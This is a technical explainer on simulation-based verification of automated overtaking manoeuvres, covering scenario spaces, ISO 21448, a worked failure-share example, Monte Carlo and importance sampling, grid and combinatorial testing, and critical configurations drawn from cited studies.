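# Simulation-based verification of automated overtaking manoeuvres in scenario spaces

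## What an overtaking manoeuvre asks of a driving function, and what verification means

Overtaking means passing a slower vehicle travelling in the same direction. On a two-lane road, with one lane each way, the overtaking vehicle has to enter the oncoming lane and return to its own before oncoming traffic arrives. In an automated car, the driving function is the software that decides on the manoeuvre and carries it out. The car it drives is the ego vehicle, and the slower one in front is the lead vehicle.

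Before such a function drives on public roads, its developers need evidence that it pulls out only when there is room. Most of that evidence has to come from simulation, because speeds, gaps and oncoming vehicles combine in far more ways than anyone could stage on a test track, and the most important combinations end in a head-on collision. Recorded traffic is of limited help. In *Data and Knowledge for Overtaking Scenarios in Autonomous Driving*, Pinto, Dutra and Fonseca (2023) found no real-world dataset devoted to overtaking and produced a synthetic one.

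Carmakers already sell systems that overtake on multi-lane freeways, where there is no oncoming traffic. Bauske and Fleig (2025), in *You Shall Not Pass*, knew of no commercial overtaking assistant for rural roads, although accidents are far more common there than on freeways. They built one that only warns the driver and tested it with 25 people in a driving simulator.

### Pulling out, passing, and returning or giving up

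An overtake has three phases, in which the ego vehicle pulls out into the other lane, drives past the lead vehicle and returns to its own lane in front of it. Before these phases, the driver estimates whether a safe overtake is possible, which *Governance & Autonomy* (2020) counts as a separate step. This means finding a large enough gap in the opposing traffic and choosing when to start and, later, when to move back in.

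The ego can also abort the manoeuvre by braking, dropping back and merging back behind the lead vehicle. This works while it is pulling out and during the first part of the pass, up to a point of no return. Bauske and Fleig put that point where the centres of the two vehicles are level. Others put it where the fronts are level, or where the ego's centre reaches the other car's rear bumper, so "aborted overtake" may not mean quite the same thing in two studies. Some planners can abort, and *Learning Based High-Level Decision Making for Abortable Overtaking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Malayjerdi, Alcan and colleagues, 2022) reports fewer collisions in simulation when a learned component decides whether to do so.

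Without oncoming traffic, an overtake is little more than two consecutive lane changes. Palatti, Aksjonov and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving*, note that most earlier methods treat it that way, which is not enough when vehicles approach in the other lane. An ego vehicle that finds no room to move back in can wait in the passing lane on a motorway, but on a two-lane road it must move back before an oncoming vehicle reaches it, and it does not control that vehicle's speed.

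The ego vehicle gains on the lead vehicle at the difference of their speeds, perhaps 10 m/s, but approaches an oncoming vehicle at the sum of theirs, perhaps 50 m/s. At these speeds, each extra second alongside the lead vehicle shortens the gap to the oncoming vehicle by 50 m.

The driving function must also detect oncoming traffic from far enough away. Bauske and Fleig put the range of the sensors in today's cars at 250 m, but say that safe overtaking can require up to 900 m. They therefore ruled out automated overtaking, and their assistant always assumes that there is oncoming traffic.

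### Verification, scenarios and pass criteria

Verification means examining whether a finished system fulfils the requirements its developers specified beforehand. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) uses the word in this sense, following ISO 26262, the established standard for electronic faults in cars. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) uses it more narrowly, for a mathematical proof that covers every situation, and adds that such proofs do not yet scale to complex systems. It separates verification from testing, which checks a finite set of situations, and from falsification, which looks for a single situation that breaks a requirement. All three are verification in the wider sense, but the strength of the evidence they provide differs a great deal.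 Even a thousand passed tests do not show how the function behaves in the situations between them, and a single failure shows that the function can fail but not how often.

Riedmaier and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 11 billion miles of driving on American roads to show, with sufficient confidence, that an automated vehicle has fewer fatal accidents than human drivers by a set factor. The alternative to driving that far is to select the situations that matter and vary them deliberately, and the field has a fairly settled vocabulary for this.

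A scenario describes how a traffic situation unfolds over time. Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, for example "the ego vehicle overtakes a slower car on a straight two-lane road while another vehicle approaches". A logical scenario describes it with parameters and their ranges, such as a speed of 10 to 20 m/s for the slower car. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, which a simulator needs in order to run it.

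*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the scenario space of a logical scenario. If the scenario has n parameters with ranges V_1 to V_n, its space is the product V_1 × … × V_n, the set of all combinations of values that the ranges allow. A concrete scenario is one point in that set. With three parameters, the space can be pictured as a box.

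The scenario space is usually much smaller than the operational design domain, the conditions in which the function's makers intend it to work. A space defined by two speeds and a distance leaves out rain, bends, hills and cyclists, so what simulation establishes there may not hold in the rest of the domain.

To turn a scenario into a test, engineers add a pass criterion, which each run either meets or fails. The simplest criterion for overtaking is that there is no collision. Stricter criteria require a margin of distance or time, and many of them use time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would touch if both moved as a simple motion model predicts, usually at constant speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces TTC to work by Hayward in 1972 and describes it as the most used measure of its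 kind.

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) explains that time to collision (TTC) works well when one car follows another but much less well elsewhere, because the motion model often predicts no contact and the TTC is then infinite. In an overtake, while the ego vehicle is still in its own lane, a model that extends both vehicles' paths straight ahead predicts that they will pass each other safely, so the TTC to the oncoming vehicle is infinite. Once the ego vehicle has pulled out, the TTC may be six seconds. A criterion based naively on TTC would therefore detect the danger only after the decision to pull out.

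### A worked example

A simplified constant-speed model, which can be solved by hand, illustrates these terms. The road is straight, and no vehicle accelerates, brakes or reacts to another. The ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) from the moment it pulls out and must gain 60 m on the lead vehicle before it is back in its own lane. Bauske and Fleig compute this distance by adding the gaps before and after the pass to the lengths of both cars, so two gaps of 25 m and two cars of 5 m would give 60 m.

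Call the lead vehicle's speed v_l, the oncoming vehicle's speed v_o, and the distance between the ego and the oncoming vehicle at the moment of pulling out D. The ego gains on the lead vehicle at 25 − v_l metres per second, so the manoeuvre takes 60 / (25 − v_l) seconds. During that time the ego and the oncoming vehicle approach each other at 25 + v_o. They collide if

D < (25 + v_o) × 60 / (25 − v_l).

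With v_l = 15 and v_o = 25, the manoeuvre takes 6 s. The ego and the oncoming vehicle each cover 150 m in that time, so the manoeuvre needs 300 m. Dividing both sides of the condition by 25 + v_o shows that when the ego pulls out into the other lane, its TTC to the oncoming vehicle must be at least as long as the manoeuvre lasts.

Now let v_l range over 10–20 m/s, v_o over 15–30 m/s and D over 100–800 m. That is the logical scenario, and the box with these three sides is its scenario space. Suppose the function overtakes whenever D is at least 350 m and otherwise stays behind the lead vehicle. Next to the 300 m just computed, 350 m looks reasonable. The function nevertheless fails in about 4.3% of the space. The distances that the manoeuvre needs show where:

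| Lead speed v_l | Duration | Needed if v_o = 15 m/s | Needed if v_o = 25 m/s | Needed if v_o = 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 4 s | 160 m | 200 m | 220 m |
| 15 m/s | 6 s | 240 m | 300 m | 330 m |
| 18 m/s | 8.6 s | 343 m | 429 m | 471 m |
| 20 m/s | 12 s | 480 m | 600 m | 660 m |

The cause is the speed difference in the denominator. With an oncoming vehicle at 25 m/s, raising the lead vehicle's speed from 10 to 11 m/s adds about 14 m to the distance needed, while raising it from 19 to 20 m/s adds 100 m. In this model, a fast lead vehicle increases the distance most because it keeps the ego in the oncoming lane for so long, though many people would guess that a slow lead vehicle or a fast oncoming one is the problem.

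Up to a lead speed of about 15.6 m/s the function never fails, since 350 m is enough room even with an oncoming vehicle at 30 m/s. Above that speed it can fail, and does so when D is between 350 m and the distance needed. At v_l = 20 and v_o = 30, every D from 350 m up to 660 m ends in a collision. The failure share is the volume of this failing region divided by the volume of the box. Where the distance needed exceeds 350 m, integrating the excess over both speeds gives a failing volume of about 4,530. The box has a volume of 10 × 15 × 700 = 105,000, so the failure share is 4.3%. About 86% of the failing volume lies at lead speeds above 18 m/s, the top fifth of the range, where the function fails in 18.5% of all combinations.

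The 4.3% failure share counts every combination in the box equally, although real traffic does not produce them equally often. It also counts every refusal to overtake as a pass, so a function that never overtook would have a perfect score. The function stays behind in 36% of the space, and among the runs in which it pulls out, the failure share is 6.7%. The 350 m threshold is already too cautious in 9.6% of the space, where it keeps the ego vehicle behind although there is room for the manoeuvre in the model.

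The choice of pass criterion matters at least as much. Bauske and Fleig require 1.5 s to spare between the overtaking and the oncoming vehicle at the end of the manoeuvre. At a closing speed of 50 m/s, this adds 75 m to the 300 m from the first calculation, for a total of 375 m. With this margin, the same function fails in about 8.6% of the same scenario space, twice as much as before. Failure shares are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same pass criterion. The worked example continues to require only that no collision occurs.

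The model is also optimistic because it assumes a constant speed difference. Road engineers have long used such formulas, and Bauske and Fleig criticise them for neglecting acceleration. If an ego vehicle following at 15 m/s accelerates to 25 m/s at 2.4 m/s², the value that their simplest model implies on level ground, the manoeuvre takes about 8.1 s and needs roughly 383 m, so even this ordinary case would fail at a threshold of 350 m. Human drivers partly make up for the time lost in accelerating by speeding. The assistant's predictions were based on the assumption that nobody would exceed 105 km/h while overtaking, but the participants' top speeds averaged 128 km/h, and its predictions of the point of no return became accurate only after the researchers removed the limit. An automated function presumably should not speed to make up for lost time.

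Finally, the model assumes the function has an exact value for D. A threshold of 350 m is of little use to a car whose sensors reach only 250 m. The percentages here therefore illustrate a method and are not an estimate of how dangerous overtaking is.

### ISO 21448 and its four areas

The 350 m threshold is a mistake that leads to a collision even though the sensors and chips work and the software does exactly what its specification says. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, so a car could satisfy it in full and still have this function. The International Organization for Standardization published a separate standard, ISO 21448, for the remaining hazards in June 2022. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies.

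Such an insufficiency can be in the specification, as it is here, where the threshold omits the lead vehicle's speed. It can also be in performance, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either kind does harm only when a specific circumstance in the scenario, called a triggering condition, exposes it. In the worked example, the triggering condition is the fast lead vehicle.

The standard sorts scenarios by two questions: do the developers know about the scenario, and is it hazardous? This gives four areas. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that are not hazardous and Area 2 the known hazardous ones. Area 3 holds hazardous scenarios that nobody has found yet, and Area 4 the harmless ones that nobody has looked at. (The numbers for the two hazardous areas appear in the clause headings of the draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021).)

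The work aims to shrink Areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), which concerns autonomous navigation in general and not overtaking, describes how a scenario moves between areas. When a simulation exposes an unsafe layout in Area 3, the layout moves to Area 2 because engineers now know about it. It moves to Area 1 once they have found a mitigation and shown that the risk is acceptable. In the worked example, the band of fast lead vehicles is in Area 3 until somebody does the calculation.

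Verification does not have to rule out every unsafe scenario. *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by ASAM, an industry association that develops standards for testing vehicles, describes the goal as proving that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. The developers must define "sufficiently" in advance with an acceptance criterion. ISO gives the example of one accident per a certain number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the results must then demonstrate that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets that criterion.

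This last demand is the hardest to meet because it calls for evidence about hazards that nobody has found. Dense simulation of a scenario space can leave few hazards undiscovered inside it, but it cannot reveal one that depends on something the space has no parameter for, such as a second slow car just ahead of the first, filling the gap the ego vehicle needs to return to. Neurohr and colleagues add that traffic changes, so a set of scenarios that was complete when engineers drew it up may be incomplete by the time the vehicles are on the road.

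Verification tends to run in a cycle. Engineers simulate concrete scenarios and collect the failures. Machine learning groups these into failure clusters, which are runs that resemble each other and may share a cause, and marks out failure regions, which are connected parts of the scenario space where runs fail. A surrogate model, a fast learned model that predicts a simulation's result without running it, can help decide where to simulate next. All of this assumes that a small change in the parameters usually changes the outcome only a little, and Neurohr and colleagues warn that this is doubtful where learned perception is involved. People then study the regions and write guard rules, which forbid or abort the manoeuvre under stated conditions, and assertions, which are machine-checkable statements of what must hold during a run. Engineers then simulate the changed function. Each round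 leaves an uncovered region, the part of the space with neither adequate evidence of safety nor a rule, and the cycle continues until little of it remains. Parts of this procedure are also used for quite different driving tasks. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) starts at the corners of its test space and then narrows in on the boundary between passing and failing runs. For the overtaking function with its 350 m threshold, the first round ends with a failure region at high lead-vehicle speeds, and the obvious next step is a guard rule that accounts for that speed.

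## Random simulation: how often does the manoeuvre fail?

The 4.3% failure share in the worked example came from an integral, which was possible only because the model is one short formula. A real driving function in a detailed simulator has no such formula, but engineers can run the simulator many times with randomly chosen values and count the failures, which is called Monte Carlo testing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, separates three tasks in simulation-based testing: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Monte Carlo testing is for the third task.

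### From random runs to a failure rate

Engineers first choose a probability distribution for every parameter. They then draw a value from each distribution to get a concrete scenario, simulate it and check the pass criterion. After n runs with k failures, the estimated failure probability is k/n.

In the worked example, the simplest choice is to make every lead speed, oncoming speed and distance in the box equally likely. A hundred runs then produce about four failures on average, though one batch may produce two and the next seven. The standard error measures this scatter. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true failure probability and n is the number of runs, which comes to about two percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. With only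 four failures the approximation is crude, and an exact calculation gives 1.1% to 9.9%. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is ten times smaller, and 430 failures give an interval of 3.9% to 4.7%.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a scenario with thirty parameters needs no more runs than one with three if the failure probability is the same.

The rarer the failures, the more runs random simulation needs to estimate their probability precisely. *Simulation-based Methods for the Validation of Highly Automated Driving* (Jesenski, 2026) gives the standard error relative to the failure probability p as √((1 − p)/(pn)), where n is the number of runs. Reducing this relative error to 10% takes about 100/p runs, or some 2,200 for the function with the 350 m threshold. If its developers forbid it to overtake any lead vehicle faster than 17 m/s, the failure share falls to about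 0.11%, and the same relative precision takes about 90,000 runs.

### When no run fails

A thousand runs of this improved function contain about one failure on average. The chance of no failures is 0.9989 to the power of 1,000, or about one in three. In that case, the estimate k/n and the standard error calculated from it are both zero, even though the function can fail.

A better calculation asks how high the failure probability could be without making such a clean result implausible. If runs fail independently with probability p, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

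n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. A thousand runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.3%, which is almost three times the improved function's actual failure share.

A function that fails in fewer than 0.3% of runs can still fail the test. Showing that the failure probability is below 0.3% takes 1,000 runs without a failure, and a function has a 90% chance of completing them only if it fails about once in 10,000 runs, a rate about 28 times lower than 0.3%.

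ISO 21448 contains the same rule for test driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* gives the distance to drive without a hazardous event as −ln(α)/A, where A is the accepted rate of such events per kilometre and α is the permitted chance of passing a system that exceeds this rate. With α at 5%, the distance is 3/A. The formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant average rate, and the test drives must also cover the relevant scenarios. If an event occurs, the test has failed, and the testers may not drive on until the average looks acceptable, because that would let too many unsafe systems through. They can plan from the start to tolerate one event, but the distance then rises to 4.7/A. If the developers change the system, a new test begins.

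Jesenski's figures for Germany give about 7 fatal accidents per billion kilometres driven. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle matches that rate would take roughly 420 million kilometres without a fatal accident, repeated for each new software version. Doing this in a simulator costs much less, but the simulated result depends on how the scenarios were chosen.

### The same function, a different failure rate

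A uniform draw measures what share of the scenario space fails, which is useful for comparing two versions of a function but is not the risk on the road. In the worked example, with the original 350 m threshold and the same box, the failure rate varies widely when only the distribution of the lead vehicle's speed changes. If the probability density rises steadily from zero at 10 m/s to its maximum at 20 m/s, so that most lead vehicles are fairly fast, the function fails in 7.7% of runs. If the density falls steadily instead, the same function fails in 0.9% of runs, and each rate is correct for its distribution.

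To estimate risk on the road, engineers have to draw from a distribution fitted to traffic data. They also need to multiply the failure rate per overtaking situation by the number of such situations per kilometre to get a failure rate per kilometre. The distribution must fit the parameters jointly, because speeds and gaps depend on one another in real traffic and independent draws would produce combinations that hardly ever occur. Jesenski therefore trained a model on highD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic. The model places vehicles one after another, each with a speed and gap that depend on its neighbours. No such dataset exists for overtaking, so its published failure rates come from traffic that the researchers invented.

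### Failure rates in two overtaking studies

Pagojus, Miller and colleagues (2021) report one such rate in *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Real-time Overtaking Planning*. Their ego vehicle plans with a model checker, a program that searches every possible course of events in a simplified, finite model. They give the model checker the statement "no overtake ever succeeds". If the statement is false, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of actions that completes an overtake without a collision, and the ego vehicle carries it out.

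The simulated road is straight and rural, with one lane each way. All other vehicles drive at a constant 25 km/h, and the ego vehicle can reach 50 km/h. Whenever a vehicle drops out of range, the simulation adds a new one at random. The new gap between oncoming vehicles is about 170, 250, 340 or 420 m, and the longest is the most likely. A run continues until the ego vehicle crashes or the model checker finds no plan.

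Pagojus and colleagues made 12 runs, in which the ego vehicle overtook a total of 2,672 vehicles over 525 km. Every run ended in a failure, the earliest after 44 overtakes and the latest after 515. The overall failure rate was 0.45%, or one failure per 223 overtakes. If overtakes fail independently, the 95% confidence interval for this rate is about 0.23% to 0.74%, which is wide because there were only 12 failures.

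Pagojus and colleagues traced 11 of the failures to sensing and one to steering. In six cases the sensors reported a gap between two vehicles where there was none. In three they reported a vehicle that did not exist, so the ego vehicle found no space to return to its lane, and in two they placed two vehicles in the same stretch of road. The model checker always found a plan, so by the 3/n rule it fails to find one in fewer than about one in 890 overtakes for this traffic. Its plans were free of collisions in the model, but in the 11 sensing failures the model contained wrong vehicle positions.

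The failure rate does not apply to real roads. The researchers made the ego vehicle overtake as often as possible to save time, so it overtook about five vehicles per kilometre. The sensor errors came from the way the simulation software implements its laser range finder. The researchers also paused the simulation for about three seconds each time the planner ran, which is impossible in real traffic.

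Pinto and colleagues built their synthetic dataset from 276 random simulations in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They drew the vehicles' types, positions and speeds at random, along with one of several weather presets. The road is one-way with five lanes, so there is no oncoming traffic. A script tells the ego vehicle to overtake whatever the circumstances, which means that the results describe the script and not a driving function that weighs up the situation. The researchers sorted the runs into five outcomes:

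| Outcome | Runs | Share | Mean distance to lead vehicle | Mean ego speed | Mean fog setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed legally | 29 | 11% | 56 m | 78 km/h | 4% |
| Completed illegally | 117 | 42% | 39 m | 84 km/h | 50% |
| Not completed, no collision | 32 | 12% | 39 m | 76 km/h | 38% |
| Collision | 68 | 25% | 32 m | 88 km/h | 48% |
| No attempt | 30 | 11% | 44 m | 55 km/h | 59% |

The distances, speeds and fog settings apply to the moment of pulling out, except in the last row, where they are averages over the run. The failure rate again depends on the pass criterion. It is 25% (confidence interval about 20% to 30%) if only collisions count as failures, and 67% if illegal overtakes count as well.

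Runs that ended in a collision began closer to the lead vehicle and at a higher speed than the others. The link between clear air and legal overtaking is less certain. No legal overtake began with fog set above 7% or from less than 40 m away, so the rules for what counts as legal may explain part of the link. The weather presets also mostly paired fog with darkness (correlation 0.91), so their effects cannot be separated in this data.

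Pinto and colleagues also tested each factor for a statistical association with the outcome. The association was significant for the ego vehicle's speed, its speed advantage and its distance from the lead vehicle, but not for the number of vehicles (p = 0.69). Yet collisions occurred in 15% of their runs with three vehicles and 39% of those with six. The five outcomes have no natural order, so a single correlation across them can easily miss such a trend.

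The lead vehicle's speed matters a great deal in the worked example, but here its mean hardly differs between the five outcomes, staying between 57 and 64 km/h. This is plausible on a one-way road, where spending longer in the passing lane does not bring the ego vehicle closer to oncoming traffic. The speeds need some caution because CARLA would not change lanes on command above 40 km/h, so the researchers ran everything at a third of the intended speed and converted the results. This conversion does not preserve braking distance, which grows with the square of speed.

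### Importance sampling: drawing failures more often

For a function that rarely fails, nearly all random runs are uneventful. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) say in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that direct Monte Carlo estimation is often impractical for this reason. Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006) had already applied it to driver assistance systems in *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems*, using each round of simulations to decide where to sample in the next.

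Let f(x) be the original probability density of a scenario x, and let F(x) be 1 if the scenario fails and 0 if it passes. The failure probability is the average of F under f. Engineers draw x₁ to xₙ from another density g instead and calculate

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ).

If g makes a scenario a hundred times as likely as f does, a failure in that scenario counts as a hundredth of a failure. The expected result is the same as with ordinary sampling, as long as g can produce every scenario in which the manoeuvre fails.

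The improved function fails in 0.11% of the box. All its failures have lead speeds between 15.5 and 17 m/s, oncoming speeds between 21 and 30 m/s and distances between 350 and 415 m. Sampling uniformly from this smaller box makes each scenario in it about 120 times as likely to be drawn, and about 135 of 1,000 runs fail. Dividing that failure rate by 120 gives an estimate of 0.11% for the full box, with a relative standard error of 8%. Sampling uniformly from the full box would need about 138,000 runs to be as precise.

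The saving depends on choosing the right box. If the engineers had started it at 16.5 m/s, they would have missed a quarter of the failing volume and reported a failure rate of 0.08%, and the error bars would not have shown the mistake.

In practice engineers do not know the box and have to find it by simulation. Jesenski does this for an automated car on a motorway, surrounded by vehicles that follow simple driver models. The method simulates 10,000 scenarios, picks out the most critical 2%, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats this until those 2% are collisions. It adjusts only a few parameters that matter for safety, such as how fast the vehicle ahead wants to drive and how slowly the driver behind reacts. Three experiments compare the number of runs needed for the same standard error:

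| What counts as a failure | Estimated probability per run | Ordinary runs | Runs with importance sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision of the ego vehicle | 0.006% | 650,000 | 6,086 | 107 |
| Critical situation for which the ego vehicle is to blame | 0.0003% | 400,000 | 806 | 496 |
| Collision with the vehicle ahead | 0.03% | 330,000 | 2,989 | 110 |

These factors leave out the runs needed to find the new distribution. Going by Jesenski's settings, that took about 70,000 runs in the first experiment, so the whole procedure reduced the number of runs by a factor of eight or nine at that precision, not 107. The factor of 496 is also uncertain, because the 400,000 ordinary runs contained only two failures. Even so, importance sampling helps most with the rarest failures. Jesenski estimates that ordinary sampling in the second experiment would have needed 13.9 million runs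 and more than 180 days of computing to give a good result, while the search for the new distribution took about 110,000 runs.

The first two experiments also show why the pass criterion must be chosen carefully. In the first experiment, importance sampling produced about 28,500 collisions, and other vehicles were at fault in most of them. A collision rate can therefore reflect the behaviour of the simulated drivers more than that of the driving function.

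All three experiments concern motorway driving. For overtaking on a two-lane road, the sampler would also have to find the dangerous combinations of the oncoming vehicle's speed and distance, and there is no published figure for how many runs it would save there.

The method can also miss part of the failure region. If the new distribution draws some failing scenarios only very rarely, each of them carries a very large weight and most batches of runs contain none, so the estimate is correct on average but usually too low. Jesenski had this problem when the starting positions came directly from recorded traffic and the method could not shift them. The workaround, letting each scene settle for 1.6 seconds before judging it, changed the scenarios and therefore the collision rates. A later version could also shift the starting positions and no longer needed the workaround.

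Other samplers learn to steer a simulation into failures, so their failure counts must be weighted to correct for this steering before they can be used as failure rates. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that probabilities from accelerated sampling may be misleading.

Ordinary random runs do not reliably show where the failures lie. In the worked example with the original threshold, failures begin at a lead speed of about 15.6 m/s, but they are so rare just above that speed that more than half of all batches of 100 runs contain no failures below 18 m/s. Engineers who looked only at the failed runs could easily conclude that the function is safe up to 18 m/s and set their limit about 2.4 m/s too high.

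## Systematic simulation: stepping through the scenario space

Random runs cluster in some parts of the scenario space and leave gaps in others. Engineers can avoid this by choosing the points themselves. The simplest way is to use a grid, picking a few values of each parameter and simulating every combination.

### Grids

In the worked example, suppose engineers test the lead speed v_l every 2.5 m/s, the oncoming speed v_o every 5 m/s and the distance D every 100 m. That makes 5 × 4 × 8 = 160 runs. With the original threshold of 350 m, nine runs fail, eight at a lead speed of 20 m/s and one at 17.5 m/s. None fail at 15 m/s or below, so it is immediately clear that the failures occur with fast lead vehicles. The grid's failure share of 5.6% is higher than the true 4.3%, mainly because a fifth of the runs have the worst possible lead speed.

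The developers now forbid overtaking when the speed difference is under 8 m/s, which rules out lead vehicles faster than 17 m/s. The same 160 runs then contain no failures. But this is the improved function from the previous section, which still fails in 0.11% of the space, at lead speeds between about 15.6 and 17 m/s. The grid has runs at 15 and 17.5 m/s but none in between, so it misses these failures. A grid is only certain to hit a box-shaped failure region if the region is at least as wide as the grid's step in every parameter. A grid without failures also doesn't give an upper bound of 3/n on the failure probability, because that calculation assumes random draws.

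Halving all three steps gives 9 × 7 × 15 = 945 runs, two of which fail. Finding them is partly luck, because both have a distance of exactly 350 m. If the function's threshold were 351 m, the failure region would be almost the same, but the finer grid would miss it too. 945 random runs would have about a 65% chance of hitting the failure region at least once.

The computing time for a grid also grows quickly with the number of parameters. With k values for each of n parameters, a full grid needs k^n runs. Ten parameters with five values each require almost 10 million runs, which would take 113 days at one second per run.

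### Combinatorial and boundary testing

Combinatorial testing, also known as t-way testing, drops the demand for every combination. It only requires that for any t parameters, every combination of their values occurs in at least one run. One run covers many such combinations at once, so the number of runs grows very slowly as parameters are added. Boundary testing instead uses the ends of each range, and places where the behaviour should change. With five values per parameter, the approximate minimum numbers of runs are:

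| Method | 3 parameters | 6 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 125 | 15,625 | 9,765,625 |
| Every triple of values (3-way) | 125 | 125 | a few hundred |
| Every pair of values (2-way) | 25 | 25 | a few dozen |
| All corners (lowest and highest values only) | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |

Forty runs are enough to cover every pair of values in the 160-run grid. They must include a failure, because a lead speed of 20 m/s with a distance of 400 m ends in a collision at all four oncoming speeds. At 17.5 m/s and 400 m, however, the function fails only if the oncoming vehicle drives at 30 m/s, and a 2-way test may leave out that combination. Overtaking failures usually depend on both speeds and the distance together, so covering only pairs is a weak choice here. The method suits parameters whose values are chosen from a list of options. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis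 and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of test methods, mentions it as a way to choose road layouts and traffic patterns.

Testing only the corners would be worse. All eight corners of the worked example pass, because at 100 m the function stays behind and at 800 m there is room for any overtake. The failures begin at the function's threshold, in the middle of the range. Adding distances of 349 and 350 m makes 16 runs, two of which fail. For the improved function, a single run at the boundary produces a failure that did not occur in the 160 grid runs. With a lead speed of 17 m/s, the highest that the rule allows, an oncoming speed of 30 m/s and a distance of 350 m, the overtake needs 412 m and ends in a collision. However, engineers have to know the boundary to choose such a run, and a learned driving function has no written threshold to look up.

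### Choosing and dividing the parameters

Besides traffic parameters, engineers can step through the severity of a fault, such as a sensor that overestimates the distance to the oncoming vehicle by e metres. The function with the 350 m threshold then pulls out when the true distance is only 350 − e metres. At a lead speed of 15 m/s and an oncoming speed of 25 m/s, the overtake needs 300 m, so the function tolerates an error of up to 50 m. If the oncoming speed is 30 m/s, the function tolerates only 20 m. Such a sweep measures the function's margin, which a pass or fail result alone does not.

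Parameters that engineers leave out can also change a test's result. Li and colleagues report that driving software can pass a test but fail it after testers rotate the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map, with all distances and speeds unchanged. In another test, a car merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 m from the merging point. When the researchers added a second vehicle 10 m behind that one, the car waited for both, although the second vehicle did not reduce the space the car had used to merge. Both outcomes are safe, but a scenario space with only one arriving vehicle would not have revealed the difference.

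Each added parameter multiplies the size of the grid, but testing parts of the driving function separately can reduce the number of runs. If five of ten parameters affect only perception and the other five affect only planning, two separate grids with five values per parameter need 2 × 3,125 = 6,250 runs, compared with almost 10 million for a single grid. Real sub-functions share parameters, so the reduction is smaller. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Functional decomposition*, estimated that testing the parts separately would reduce the number of tests for a motorway driving function by a factor of 20 to 130. They calculated this from assumed ranges and step sizes, not from a completed test programme.

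Testing the parts separately can also miss failures that arise between them. A test of the planner alone, given correct vehicle positions, would have found none of the eleven sensing failures in the overtaking simulation by Pagojus and colleagues.

### Critical configurations

Another way to find the right boundary is to calculate it from the vehicle's ability to brake and accelerate, as Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) do in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They look for critical configurations, which are starting positions and speeds that leave the ego vehicle just enough room to go ahead safely. The method applies wherever the ego vehicle has to give way, for example at a junction or when it changes lanes.

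For a lane change, it considers two other vehicles in the new lane. An arriving vehicle approaches from behind, at a distance x_a from the point where the ego enters the lane, and a front vehicle is x_f ahead of that point. The ego drives at a constant speed v_e and covers a distance x_e while changing lanes, which takes x_e/v_e seconds. B(v) is the distance it takes to brake from speed v to a standstill. In the worst case, the arriving vehicle drives at the speed limit v_max until the ego is in the lane and only then brakes, while the front vehicle is stationary. There is enough room if

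x_a ≥ v_max × x_e/v_e + B(v_max) and x_f ≥ B(v_e).

In the 2024 tests, x_e was 13.5 m and the speed limit was 80 km/h. One of the tested cars, travelling at 10 m/s, takes 1.35 s to change lanes. The arriving vehicle covers 30 m in that time and then needs about 60 m to brake, so it must be at least 90 m away. The front vehicle must be at least 17 m ahead. The critical configuration has exactly these two distances.

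If the arriving vehicle is further away or slower, or the front vehicle is further ahead, any way of driving that was safe before is still safe, and others may become safe too. In their later comparison of methods, Li and colleagues use this to define one test as harder than another if every safe way of driving in it is also safe in the other. A function that passes the hardest test that still allows a safe lane change should therefore pass all the easier ones, so a few runs could replace a whole grid.

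It follows from the geometry that more room never removes a safe option. But the argument also depends on the function continuing to choose a safe option. The researchers call this assumption about the software "rationality".

They give two reasons for testing close to the critical configuration. If a test is too easy, an unsafe function can pass by luck. For instance, two cars approaching a merging point at the same speed are never both within 5 m of it if their distances from it differ by more than 10 m, even when one ignores the other. If a test is too hard, no driver could avoid the collision, so a failure provides no information about the function.

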